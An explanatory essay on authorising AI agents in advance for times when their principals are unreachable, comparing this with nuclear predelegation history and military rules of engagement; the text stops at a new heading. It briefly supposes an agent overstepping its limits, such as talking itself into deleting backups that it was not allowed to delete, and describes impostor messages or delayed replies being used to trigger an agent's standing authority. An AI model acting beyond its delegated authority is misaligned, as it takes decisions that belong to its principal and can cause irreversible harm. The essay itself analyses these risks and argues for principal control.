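# Authorising AI agents in advance for times when the people they answer to cannot be reached

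## What does it mean to authorise an AI agent in advance?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone. It may send messages, change files, spend money or run other software, usually over many steps and without a person directing each one. Its principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that gives it authority. Principals often tell agents to refer certain decisions to them, but this works only if someone answers. To authorise an agent in advance, the principal decides what it may do alone when nobody answers, under which conditions and for how long.

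In an invented example, an engineer who runs a small online shop leaves an agent to move the shop's records to a new server overnight. She has told it to ask her before it deletes anything or spends money. At 2:50 a.m. the old server is almost out of disk space, and if the disk fills, the shop will stop taking orders. The agent could rent extra storage for about $40 or delete a folder of old backups that looks redundant. It needs her approval for either, so it sends her a message, but she is asleep.

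If she woke and typed "yes, rent it", the agent would have live authority, which is permission given at the time of the action. Predelegation is permission given beforehand, which the agent can use under stated conditions without asking again. For example, before going to bed she might have written that, until eight in the morning, the agent may spend up to $100 renting storage for that server if free space falls below 5 percent and she has not replied within fifteen minutes.

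The trigger is the condition that must hold before the agent may use the authority, here a nearly full disk and 15 minutes without a reply. The scope is the set of actions, targets and amounts that the authority covers. The agent may spend up to $100 renting storage for that server, but it may not delete backups, even if they look redundant. Expiry ends the authority at a set time or event without anyone having to withdraw it, so at eight the agent goes back to asking. If she had left out the expiry, authority she meant to give for one night would still be in force months later, after she had forgotten about it.

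### Five ways of being unavailable

The engineer is only slow to answer. She will reply, probably around seven, so what matters is how much harm the delay does. If nothing will break before then, the agent can leave the question in her inbox and work on other parts of the job. But if the disk will fill at four, the agent needs either authority granted in advance or a way to wake her. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, list the agent's options as acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control, and say the choice should account for response delays and actions already under way. Waiting has effects here too, because orders keep arriving in the meantime.

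A principal may be awake and willing to respond but cut off because a cable or a company network has failed. Her habits don't indicate how long the outage will last. She can neither grant nor withdraw permission while it lasts, so the agent must already have whatever authority it is meant to have, and that authority must expire by itself. This form of the problem is very old. In their history of advance authorisation in war, *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), the political scientist Peter Feaver and the cyber-security specialist Kenneth Geers recall that for centuries naval commanders left port with orders on what their governments expected of them while out of communication range.

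An overloaded principal can be reached, but she has forty requests waiting. Asking her again makes the backlog worse, as an operator of driverless cars found during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025. It helps to decide whole classes of routine question once, in advance, so that they never enter her queue. Mirsky and colleagues add that referring a decision to a person is ineffective if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to judge it. Someone who approves the fortieth request after a two-second glance has authorised it live but barely considered it.

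A principal who is incapacitated or dead will not reply for months, if ever. Predelegation is of limited use here, because the person who grants it expects to come back. Nobody will read the log, correct a misjudgement or renew the permission, so someone else eventually has to become the principal. One American nuclear plan, Project Furtherance, applied "in the event the President has been killed or cannot be found", according to a declassified 1968 memo quoted by Feaver and Geers. The phrase covers two different absences with a single instruction, although a president who cannot be found may return within the hour and want the decision back.

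Sometimes a reply arrives but may come from an impostor. A message from the engineer's account at three in the morning, telling the agent to delete the backups, could come from her or from someone who has stolen her password. Waiting longer doesn't settle which, so the agent needs a way to check who is giving the instruction. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes the authentication codes that nuclear forces use to prove that the person giving an instruction is legally entitled to give it. The agent should treat an instruction that fails the check as no reply. But an intruder who can forge her messages may also be able to block them, which the check doesn't prevent. If the agent's advance authority depends partly on fifteen minutes without a reply, anyone who can delay her replies for that long can help to activate it.

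In all of these situations except the impostor's message, the agent may see only that it has sent a request and received no reply. It cannot observe whether its principal is asleep, so a usable trigger has to depend on things it can observe, such as the minutes since the request or whether the message was delivered. The principal can still separate the cases roughly by time. For example, the principal might let the agent rent storage after fifteen minutes of silence and have a named colleague take over after three days.

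### The always/never dilemma

Any rule of this kind can fail by blocking action that is needed or by allowing action that should not happen. The standard account of this conflict comes from nuclear strategy, where Feaver named it the always/never dilemma. Political leaders wanted nuclear weapons always to be available for use, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without proper authorisation. Many measures that served one aim put the other at risk. For example, a lock that opens only with a code from the capital stops a rogue officer from using the weapon, but it also stops a loyal officer from using it after the capital has been destroyed.

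Writers on nuclear command state the dilemma slightly differently, and the difference matters when the principal is absent. Lewis and Tertrais write that the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never when there has been no legal order. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), writes instead of weapons that states can always use when they want to and that nobody uses otherwise. The two versions are nearly equivalent when the principal can be reached. When the principal cannot be reached, there is no order, so an agent under a rule that requires live orders does nothing, even if the principal would want it to act.

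So the version about wants is the better one to translate. An AI agent can err by failing to act when the principal would have wanted it to, or by acting when she would not have wanted it to. In the first case, the shop goes down for lack of $40 of storage. In the second, the agent deletes the only copy of last year's accounts because the folder looked redundant. "Would have wanted" is a guess. The engineer can say in the morning what she would have chosen, but by then she knows how things turned out. Predelegation helps by replacing part of the guess with something she wrote down beforehand.

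Both errors occur in ordinary work. Mirsky and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that organises someone's busy week. It may be fine for the assistant to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. If it asks for confirmation too often, it is hardly worth having, and if it acts too independently, it goes against what the user expects. When an agent meets a doubtful decision every night, its principal can count the errors of each kind and adjust the rule, at least where the errors are small enough to survive. The American military could not learn this way from nuclear war because, as Feaver and Geers point out, it always prepared for one after Hiroshima and Nagasaki but never fought one.

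Feaver and Geers call the full problem a trilemma because leaders had a third demand, which was much tighter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones. This demand concerns who decides, regardless of whether the decision is good. A general who launched without orders at the moment the president would have chosen would still have made a decision that belonged to the president. For an AI agent, the equivalent demand is that the principal controls which decisions are hers and can take authority back. An agent that predicted her wishes perfectly would make neither of the two errors, but could still fail this demand if she had never agreed to let it decide.

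That objection may seem fussy when only $40 of storage is at stake. It is stronger when the sums are large, or when nobody can tell good prediction from luck. But if only the engineer can ever approve spending, she has complete control and the shop goes down while she sleeps. Feaver and Geers say that some measures that secured strict civilian control made the always/never conflict worse in the same way.

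Feaver and Geers conclude that predelegation favours "always" at the expense of the other two demands, "never" and civilian control. Predelegation is meant for when all contact has been lost, so the commander who holds it must also hold everything needed to give a valid launch order. They conclude that such a commander could make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authority, which is legal or political, from ability, which is physical, and this commander would have the ability to launch even without the authority. Narang argues that every nuclear state hands over the ability at some point, whether or not it hands over the authority, and that states differ over when.

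The engineer gives the agent the ability to rent storage before she goes to bed. Her note limits it to renting when the disk is nearly full, but the payment details work at any time, however much space is left. Unless a separate system checks that the disk is nearly full, the limit depends on the agent following the note.

### Succession, devolution and automation

Succession is another way to cover an absence. Someone else becomes the principal and takes over all of the authority. For the American presidency, the line runs from the vice president to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet. Feaver and Geers think this is too slow for a nuclear crisis. An attack could kill many of these successors at once or put them out of reach, and Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful would be ready to manage a nuclear war.

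Devolution passes command down the ranks, from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the next most senior officer. It is quicker, but Feaver and Geers doubt that civilian leaders would agree to give up so much power automatically, or that the Supreme Court would uphold it. They also describe a "multiple presidents" problem, in which a senior official regains contact and then loses it again, so two people may each have reason to think they are in command.

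The best-known example of predelegation is President Eisenhower's instructions to American commanders in the 1950s. Legal authority stays with the president, who gives the commander a conditional permission, as narrow or as wide as the president likes, and can resume control if communications return. Feaver and Geers prefer predelegation to both alternatives for these reasons, and also because it is essentially free, whereas a communications network hardened against every disaster would be ruinously expensive. Their preference depends on political leaders fully understanding what they are signing.

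Their case against succession applies only partly to AI agents. A missile strike will not remove the engineer and her colleagues in the same minute, and a colleague on call who knows the system is a good successor for the night, probably better than any note the engineer could write. The objection about multiple presidents applies almost unchanged. If the engineer wakes at five and approves something her colleague refused at four, the agent has two principals and needs a rule for choosing between them.

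Full automation is the hardest to distinguish from predelegation. Feaver and Geers worry that predelegation brings some automaticity, and they compare it to the interlocking mobilisations of the First World War and to the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for retaliating even if the leadership had been killed. Lewis and Tertrais dispute the Soviet example. They say that the Soviet Union never put the Dead Hand into practice, and that Perimetr, the Russian system people confuse with it, must be switched on and keeps a person involved in the decision.

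In the nuclear setting, delegation differs from automation because a human commander can look at the situation and decline to act. When the delegate is itself software, the difference has to lie in its judgement. A script that rents storage whenever free space drops below 5 percent is automation. An agent acting on the engineer's note can notice that the disk reading is faulty, or that $10 of storage would be enough, and hold back. The same judgement also lets it persuade itself that she really meant it to delete the backups. Feaver and Geers see this tension in the instructions to nuclear commanders, which had to balance stated conditions against implied flexibility, although wide latitude in interpreting them was undesirable with nuclear weapons. The principal has to decide each time how much latitude to leave, and a sensible answer depends on how much harm the agent could do by acting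 on the worst reading of her instructions.

### Longer tasks, more decisions

An agent that finishes a task in two minutes while its principal watches rarely has to cope with her absence. Agents now take on much longer work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks models can complete using a "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The leading model then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

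The 27 hours are how long the work would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states explicitly that the figure is not how long an agent runs. METR's researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, fit a curve for the model's chance of success against that time, and read off the time at which the chance is 50 percent. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent worked at four times human speed, for example, a 27-hour task would take it just under seven hours.

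The agent can do this work in one night. A person would need more than three eight-hour days, and could ask someone questions on several mornings along the way. The agent can reach all of those questions before the principal is available the next morning. A longer horizon therefore makes advance authority more useful, even if no agent ever runs for longer than it does today.

This does not mean that principals can safely hand over any task shorter than 27 hours, because that figure assumes success only half the time. METR (2026) cautioned in January that some tasks where reliability is critical and the result is hard to check are only worth automating at success rates of 98 percent or more. METR also expects that an agent which needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. If that is right, questions like the one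 waiting for the engineer at ten to three in the morning will come up less often as agents improve, but they will be harder to answer.

The tasks used to calculate the horizon figures also don't include the situation the engineer's agent is in. METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can score. An agent can do well on them without having to recognise that a decision belongs to somebody else.

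## What did nuclear states learn from authorising commanders in advance?

In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised a few generals and admirals to use nuclear weapons without asking first, if an attack left no time to ask or nobody to answer. He wanted them to remember that the decision still belonged to him. Censors still withhold parts of his instructions, but the published parts show how he tried to limit the authority he gave.

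President Eisenhower's first advance authorisation, in 1956, let American forces fire nuclear weapons at bombers attacking the country, according to the chronology in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Feaver and Geers think the case for authorising commanders in advance is strongest for defensive weapons like these. Crews have very little time to use them, and a mistaken shot would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, whereas a mistaken offensive strike would explode on enemy soil and put the enemy under great pressure to hit back.

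The broader instructions took longer. Eisenhower approved guidelines in May 1957 but didn't approve detailed orders until late 1959. Those orders went to the commanders responsible for the Atlantic, Europe and the long-range nuclear forces of Strategic Air Command.

### Eisenhower's conditions

Eisenhower's instructions authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons only in response to certain kinds of attack. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists them: a submarine launching missiles at the United States, an air attack on a major American force, a major assault on foreign territory that major American forces occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. The word "major" was there to stop a border skirmish from turning into a nuclear war. But Burr points out that the scenarios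 for forces overseas mostly didn't distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks, so if Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first.

The commander also had to be unable to get a decision from the president or his stand-in. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the copy that the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to Strategic Air Command, granted the authority "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by either of them. An early draft, as summarised in Wellerstein (2020), *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, was looser and let a commander act when "in the judgment of the operational commander" there was no time for a presidential decision. The later word "clearly" set a stricter condition than a commander's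 impression that time was short, although in practice he still had to judge whether it was met.

The test covers cases where the president is dead or cut off, and cases where the commander could telephone him but thinks there is no time. The second kind is easier to abuse, and Eisenhower's successors guarded against this by keeping a separate duty to consult the president. According to a 1964 summary by the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, published by the National Security Archive, a commander under attack had to "make every effort" to do so, as far as this was consistent with preserving his command, so one who believed that his forces were minutes from destruction could stop trying.

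The partly censored orders in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* set out how a commander at sea could conclude that Washington had been attacked if it stopped answering. He had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them. He could assume that an attack had occurred only after establishing by set procedures that communication was impossible. Allowing him to infer an attack from silence fits awkwardly with Eisenhower's insistence, which the National Security Archive quotes from the drafting papers, that a commander must know "in fact" that the nuclear attack had happened. The engineer's note in the online shop example requires less checking. Fifteen minutes without a reply is enough, and the agent need not try her phone.

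Eisenhower also limited the scope of the authority. If the United States came under nuclear attack, commanders could retaliate only against "the enemy identified as responsible", according to the Office of the Historian. If the attack was on American forces abroad, commanders could strike the attacking forces but not the Soviet Union's own territory. Eisenhower also worried about commanders passing the authority down. In December 1958 he wanted specific presidential approval before anyone delegated it further, for example to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe. AI agents that hand parts of a job to other agents raise the same problem, since limits on the first agent do little if they aren't passed on to the second.

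The authority lasted "only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or whoever was empowered to act for him. Tying the expiry to an event in this way has two weaknesses. Feaver and Geers doubt that control would return smoothly to civilians during a fast-moving crisis, even though the rule looks simple. Ending the authority also does not stop a weapon already on its way. The Atlantic commander's orders partly addressed this by telling him to warn the crews of manned forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets, but nobody could recall a ballistic missile.

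The phrase about whoever was empowered to act for the president was also less clear than it looked. In March 1964 the United States had no vice president, because Lyndon Johnson had become president after Kennedy's assassination. According to notes of a White House meeting that month, power would pass straight to the secretary of defense if commanders couldn't reach the president. Burr (2012) observes in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that the Speaker of the House was next in line by law. If Johnson had died in an attack, a commander trying to find out whether his own authority had ended might have called the secretary of defense instead of the Speaker.

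### Letter and spirit

Eisenhower did much of the editing himself. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that speed might call for more delegation. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, feared that allied governments would learn of the instructions and try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces. Eisenhower answered that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

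Eisenhower didn't think careful wording was enough. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, then the deputy secretary of defense, that he had written parts of the text himself and wanted Gates to brief the commanders in person, so that all were "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit". He also wanted to approve any further guidance on how commanders should seek consent, presumably because a staff officer's explanatory note could widen their authority as easily as a change to the order could.

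There was reason to worry about how generals would interpret Eisenhower's instructions. Feaver and Geers recount that Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, had argued since 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if Washington were destroyed, and later believed that he had this authority in practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. None of the scenarios Eisenhower later approved covers planes that have not taken off. LeMay's settled view of what the country would need went further than the president's, but he was neither confused nor disloyal.

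The public record can't show whether the briefings worked, because the conditions never arose and no commander had to apply them. Decades without an unauthorised launch are reassuring evidence of the officers' restraint in peacetime, but little evidence of what they would have done if they had lost contact with Washington during a missile attack.

### Furtherance

Eisenhower's instructions outlasted his presidency. When Kennedy took office in January 1961, Bundy warned him that a subordinate who faced a large Russian military action and couldn't reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the orders in place, and they remained in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963 his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, said that predelegation was not in the American interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion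 for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance. Johnson approved it, understanding it to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

By October 1968 these orders required commanders to carry out a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied whichever of the two had attacked, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson's advisers found this alarming. If a single Soviet missile launched by mistake had killed the president, the orders could have led the United States to destroy China as well as the Soviet Union, though China had played no part in the attack.

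On 14 October, Johnson's civilian and military advisers unanimously recommended changing the commanders' instructions. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told him, "We think it is an essential change. This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the revision the next day. It allowed commanders to make a limited response against the country that had attacked, which mattered most after a small or accidental strike. They were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

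It is unclear, as Burr also says, how the order to strike both countries survived so long, given that Eisenhower's text had referred to the enemy responsible. The general war plan is probably part of the explanation. The first version, drawn up in 1960, prescribed one massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc and China together, and the commandant of the Marine Corps, David Shoup, complained that this was unfair to China if China had done nothing. A revision known as SIOP-63 then let the president hold back attacks on particular countries. But only the president could use that option, and the instructions for his absence apparently gave commanders no equivalent direction to spare China.

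Other assumptions no longer held. The United States had lost its nuclear superiority during the 1960s, which made an all-out first response much more likely to provoke one in return. China and the Soviet Union had become open rivals, and in 1967 NATO had moved away from automatic nuclear retaliation. The people who could have changed the orders knew all this, and when they finally discussed them, nobody seems to have defended the old ones.

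Secrecy probably made the delay worse. Burr notes that even analysts writing top secret government studies on the weaknesses of nuclear communications couldn't discuss predelegation, so some of the people best placed to spot an outdated assumption had no way to raise it. Review alone didn't solve the problem. Johnson had been briefed on simplified instructions in 1964 and had asked for a check that they reflected his advisers' coordinated views, but the order about China still got through.

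Eisenhower's expiry clause didn't help, because it ended the authority only after a commander had begun to use it. No published passage sets a date for the instructions themselves to lapse. The engineer could make the same mistake with her storage note. Suppose it expired at eight each morning but took effect again every evening for three years. The agent would never have authority during the day, but the note could still refer to a server she had since replaced and to prices the provider had since doubled.

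Johnson's revision reduced the harm from following the instructions exactly, but it also created more ways to misread them. An order to strike everybody requires little judgement. To make a limited response against the right country, a commander would have to work out who had attacked, with what, and whether the attack was deliberate, all with the president gone and communications failing. The available papers don't explain what "limited" meant.

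The Pentagon put the new instructions into effect only after every commander had been briefed and the Joint Chiefs had set a time, so no two commanders should have been working from different versions. The instructions also set out who would take over the authority of the commanders with the largest nuclear responsibilities if they too were unavailable. The United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some of its predelegations in 1976, although research by the analyst Bruce Blair indicates that the practice continued into the late 1980s. Whether any predelegations are still in force is not public.

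### Cuba, Britain and the Soviet Perimeter system

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly stationed short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, alongside the longer-range missiles that caused the Cuban missile crisis. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said thirty years later that Nikita Khrushchev had told the Soviet commander on the island, Issa Pliyev, that he could use the short-range weapons against an American landing if he lost contact with Moscow. Historians dispute how firm this permission was, because the defence minister never signed the written version. Once the crisis began, Moscow told Pliyev not to use nuclear weapons without its approval, and it repeated the order on 27 October. These orders reached Pliyev because the link to Moscow still worked. If an invasion had cut the link first, he would have had to rely on his memory of a spoken permission given months earlier.

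On taking office, each British prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who open the letter only if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter may tell them to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgement or to put themselves under an ally's command. The submarine carries everything it needs to launch without further contact, as Narang notes, so nothing physical prevents the crew from firing before the letter applies. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread and the successor writes new ones, so no instruction carries over automatically from one government to the next. The drawback is that nobody can review the letters, so a prime minister who wrote something ambiguous would never find out.

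The Soviet Perimeter system automated the transfer of launch authority but left a person to decide whether to launch. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how the system worked once someone had switched it on. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for an active communications link to the leadership. If it found no link, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker.

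Requiring both an explosion and a loss of contact with the leaders is a better trigger than silence alone, because neither a broken cable nor an explosion would have set off the system by itself. But the two conditions were not independent. One accidental detonation near Moscow could have met both, which is close to the case that worried McNamara.

### States that delegate in a crisis

Poorer or newer nuclear states often can't afford communications that would survive a war. Narang argues that they deal with this mainly by choosing when to give commanders control of the weapons. In peacetime Pakistan probably keeps its weapons disassembled and under tight central control. He expects that if the Indian army mobilised, Pakistan would assemble its short-range Nasr missiles and send them towards the front, where the units holding them might face few physical obstacles to firing. He suggests that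 Pakistan would then have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a battery would have to decide for himself whether the state's survival was at risk.

China seems to give its forces the ability to launch only with the launch order. It has historically stored warheads apart from missiles, and its forces reportedly rehearse putting them together after absorbing a nuclear strike. This keeps unauthorised use unlikely, but the whole force may be unable to launch if the war has destroyed the command network. American and British submarine crews, by contrast, have the ability to launch even in peacetime. Narang thinks these governments could accept that because they trusted their procedures and people.

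States that delegate only in a crisis have neither China's patience nor that confidence. Their units suddenly receive the ability to launch, in the worst conditions and with little practice. Arceneaux, a political scientist who has studied command systems in Russia, China and North Korea, argues that early delegation makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side formally crosses a red line. Both he and Narang are reasoning from what is known of command arrangements, since no such state has yet fought a war that tested them. The same problem can arise with AI agents. An agent that has asked permission for everything all year, and receives broad authority only when its principal's network fails, will first use that authority when nobody can correct it.

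North Korea has put its arrangements into law, and recently changed them. Under its 2022 nuclear law, if an attack endangered the command system over its nuclear forces, a strike would follow "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance, the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* notes that the law also let the state use nuclear weapons if an attack on its important strategic targets had happened or was imminent. These triggers are looser than Eisenhower's, because the command system can be endangered without anyone losing contact with the leader, and judging that an attack is imminent depends on a forecast.

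North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026 and published it online in November, according to Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026). Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim Jong Un, and says he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces", as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture*. This is ordinary predelegation, in which Kim chooses whether to hand over authority and the recipient chooses whether to act. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) identifies the recipient as the Nuclear Forces Command and says it is highly probable that actual practice hasn't changed. If the 2022 clause is still in force, North Korean law provides for both discretionary delegation and an automatic strike, and outsiders can't tell which would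 operate first.

### Acting without codes from above

The argument for all these arrangements is that if killing a few people would stop a government from ordering retaliation, an enemy has a reason to kill them. Letting commanders retaliate without those orders removes that reason. Predelegation also spares loyal officers a choice between disobeying the law and leaving the country defenceless.

The main argument against authorising commanders in advance is that a commander who can act without codes from above can also act without authorisation. Feaver and Geers consider that risk tolerable only if commanders have complete integrity. Even honest commanders may decide differently from their leaders. Officers who see that their weapons are about to be destroyed feel pressure to use them first, while a president might accept the loss to keep the war small.

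It is also hard to write instructions for events that nobody has seen. Feaver and Geers observe that a president can only dimly imagine the scenarios in which the authority would apply, and so can't be sure what he would want. The Furtherance papers support this view, showing that several administrations approved an order that Johnson's whole team rejected once it considered a small or accidental attack.

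States also had to decide how much to reveal. Telling an enemy that commanders can act alone strengthens deterrence, but revealing too much helps the enemy defeat the arrangement. Eisenhower chose near-total secrecy, which suggests that he valued the instructions mainly as a way to respond to an attack and secondarily as a threat.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States might need an automated response system based on artificial intelligence. As Schwartz and Horowitz present their argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones could leave so little time for a decision that an enemy might hope to destroy the command system before anyone gave an order. Lowther and McGiffin argued that an automated system would make such an attack pointless because retaliation would be certain.

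Critics of automated launch object that warning systems make mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported an American attack that wasn't happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and didn't pass the warning up the chain of command. An automatic system would have had no one to make that judgment. There is also little real data on nuclear war to train such a system on, and an enemy or a third party might hack it. Keeping a person nearby doesn't fully remove the risk of error, because people tend to trust a computer's conclusion, and a fast system may act before they can question it. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see uses for AI in detecting attacks, insist that a human should decide whether to launch.

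*Out of the Loop* tests whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use strike aircraft or missiles against its forces. Everyone read a vague warning first, then an explicit threat from Vladimir Putin to launch a nuclear strike. In some versions of the explicit threat, Putin kept the decision, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO's attack.

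In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public in 2023, respondents put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher, when the threat was automated than when Putin would decide. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing Russia's line when the threat was automated, compared with 11 percent when Putin would decide. The wording may explain part of these differences, because it stated that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. A second experiment with about 1,060 people dropped that sentence. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

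The third experiment, in October 2024, used 117 members of the British Parliament, and the pattern reversed. The MPs found the automated threat no more believable, with estimates of roughly 39 percent in both cases, and no more likely to cause an accident. Yet they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz guess that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down to a machine. Together, the three studies give moderate evidence that automation can strengthen a threat, but no evidence about whether an automated system would launch only when it should.

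Most of this benefit doesn't carry over to ordinary AI agents. A nuclear state gains from binding itself because an opponent is watching and may give way. The engineer has no such opponent, so if her agent can't be talked out of renting storage, she suffers the drawbacks of its rigidity without gaining anything.

### Generals and copies of a model

Eisenhower authorised six or seven senior officers with long careers behind them, and Gates could brief them in a few meetings. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, each with its own principal and its own note. It is easy to give every copy the same words, and the copies are already "of one mind" in a sense because they are the same model, but that is a weakness if their shared reading is wrong. LeMay's expansive view of his authority was particular to him, whereas if a model tends to read "free up space" as permission to delete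 backups, every copy that meets the phrase may delete them.

Restraint also depends on the individual. Another officer in Petrov's position might have reported the alarm as an attack. Some of the safety of human command comes from the chance that someone in the chain will disagree, and that chance is much smaller when a second copy of the same AI model checks the first.

Copies of an agent can also receive the same trigger at once. Suppose five thousand shops use the same agent as the engineer, each with a $100 limit, and a fault at one data centre fills all their disks on the same night. Together, the agents could spend $500,000 without any of them exceeding its authority, and no individual principal would see the total.

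A great advantage of identical copies is that people can rehearse them. The engineer can give a copy of her agent a thousand false disk readings, delayed replies and ambiguous folders, and rewrite the note wherever it goes wrong. Eisenhower could never have put his commanders through a thousand convincing nuclear attacks to see how each read the word "clearly". The results depend on the quality of the rehearsal, and they will mislead if the agent behaves differently on the real night, but a principal who skips the exercise gives up useful information.

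The stakes also differ. A nuclear commander might have used his authority once, with irreversible consequences, whereas most agents' acts are small and frequent enough for their principals to learn from. But small errors are easy to miss, and a few seriously harm the person affected, because an agent can delete the only copy of a firm's accounts as easily as it can rent storage.

Presidents accepted the danger of an unauthorised launch because they thought that a force unable to retaliate might invite an attack. Few principals of AI agents face a comparable threat. Feaver and Geers similarly argue that the case for taking the risk is weaker for cyber attacks, because the stakes are lower. Eisenhower also had to delegate the irreversible act itself, whereas the engineer can authorise the storage in advance and leave the decision about the deletion until morning.

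## How do standing rules let soldiers and network defenders act without asking?

No commander ever had to apply Eisenhower's instructions, but ships and patrols work under rules of engagement every day, mostly without firing. These rules are the orders that tell armed forces when and how they may use force. Governments have investigated some of the worst mistakes and published their findings.

The American version is the Standing Rules of Engagement, in force since June 2005. Much of the text is secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) has released a censored copy, and *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a handbook for US Army lawyers, explains the public parts. According to the handbook, one purpose of such rules is to keep commanders acting in line with national policy even when they may be unable to reach higher authority. The standing rules cover all American military operations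 abroad. They stay in effect until someone rescinds them, and the 2005 text was still current in 2020.

### Self-defence and the mission

A unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. It also includes force used directly to obstruct American forces in their work. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, so the commander may act before an attack begins. Under the rules, "Imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". People at any level may judge whether an attack is imminent, using the facts they have at the time.

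The commander may use force in self-defence only while the other side keeps up the hostile act or still shows hostile intent, and the response should go no further than the situation requires. If there is time, the commander should first warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. This authority ends by itself when the threat ends, much as the authority Eisenhower delegated ended once a commander could reach the president. In both cases the commander has to notice that it has ended.

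Units may also use force to carry out a mission, which is a separate ground from self-defence. Superiors may limit this use of force for political, military or legal reasons, but those limits never remove a unit's right to defend itself. *Rules of Engagement* warns lawyers that the line between the two grounds is not always clear. For example, the rules count pursuing fleeing attackers as self-defence as long as the attackers continue their hostile acts or still show hostile intent, even though the pursuit looks like an offensive.

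The government can also declare a whole force hostile. American units may then attack any member of it, whatever they are doing, unless they have surrendered or are too sick or badly wounded to fight. Commanders no longer have to guess at intentions, but misidentifying someone becomes much more dangerous.

Supplemental measures adapt the rules to a particular mission. Some permit a weapon or tactic that is otherwise off limits, and these generally need approval from the president, the defense secretary or one of the most senior commanders. Others restrict what forces may do. Lower commanders can impose these without asking, but if they tighten rules that the defense secretary approved, they must tell the secretary as soon as practicable. This notice matters because a cautious officer who bans too much can leave troops unable to act when leaders in Washington would want them to.

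Many situations will fall outside any written measure, so the default matters. Abroad, commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted or reserved. Under the companion rules for operations inside the United States, they need the defense secretary's permission for any weapon or tactic the rules don't approve. The engineer with the online shop faces the same choice when she writes her note. A list of what the agent may do would stop it from taking useful actions she didn't foresee, while a list of only what it may not do would leave it free to take harmful ones.

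### An unidentified aircraft

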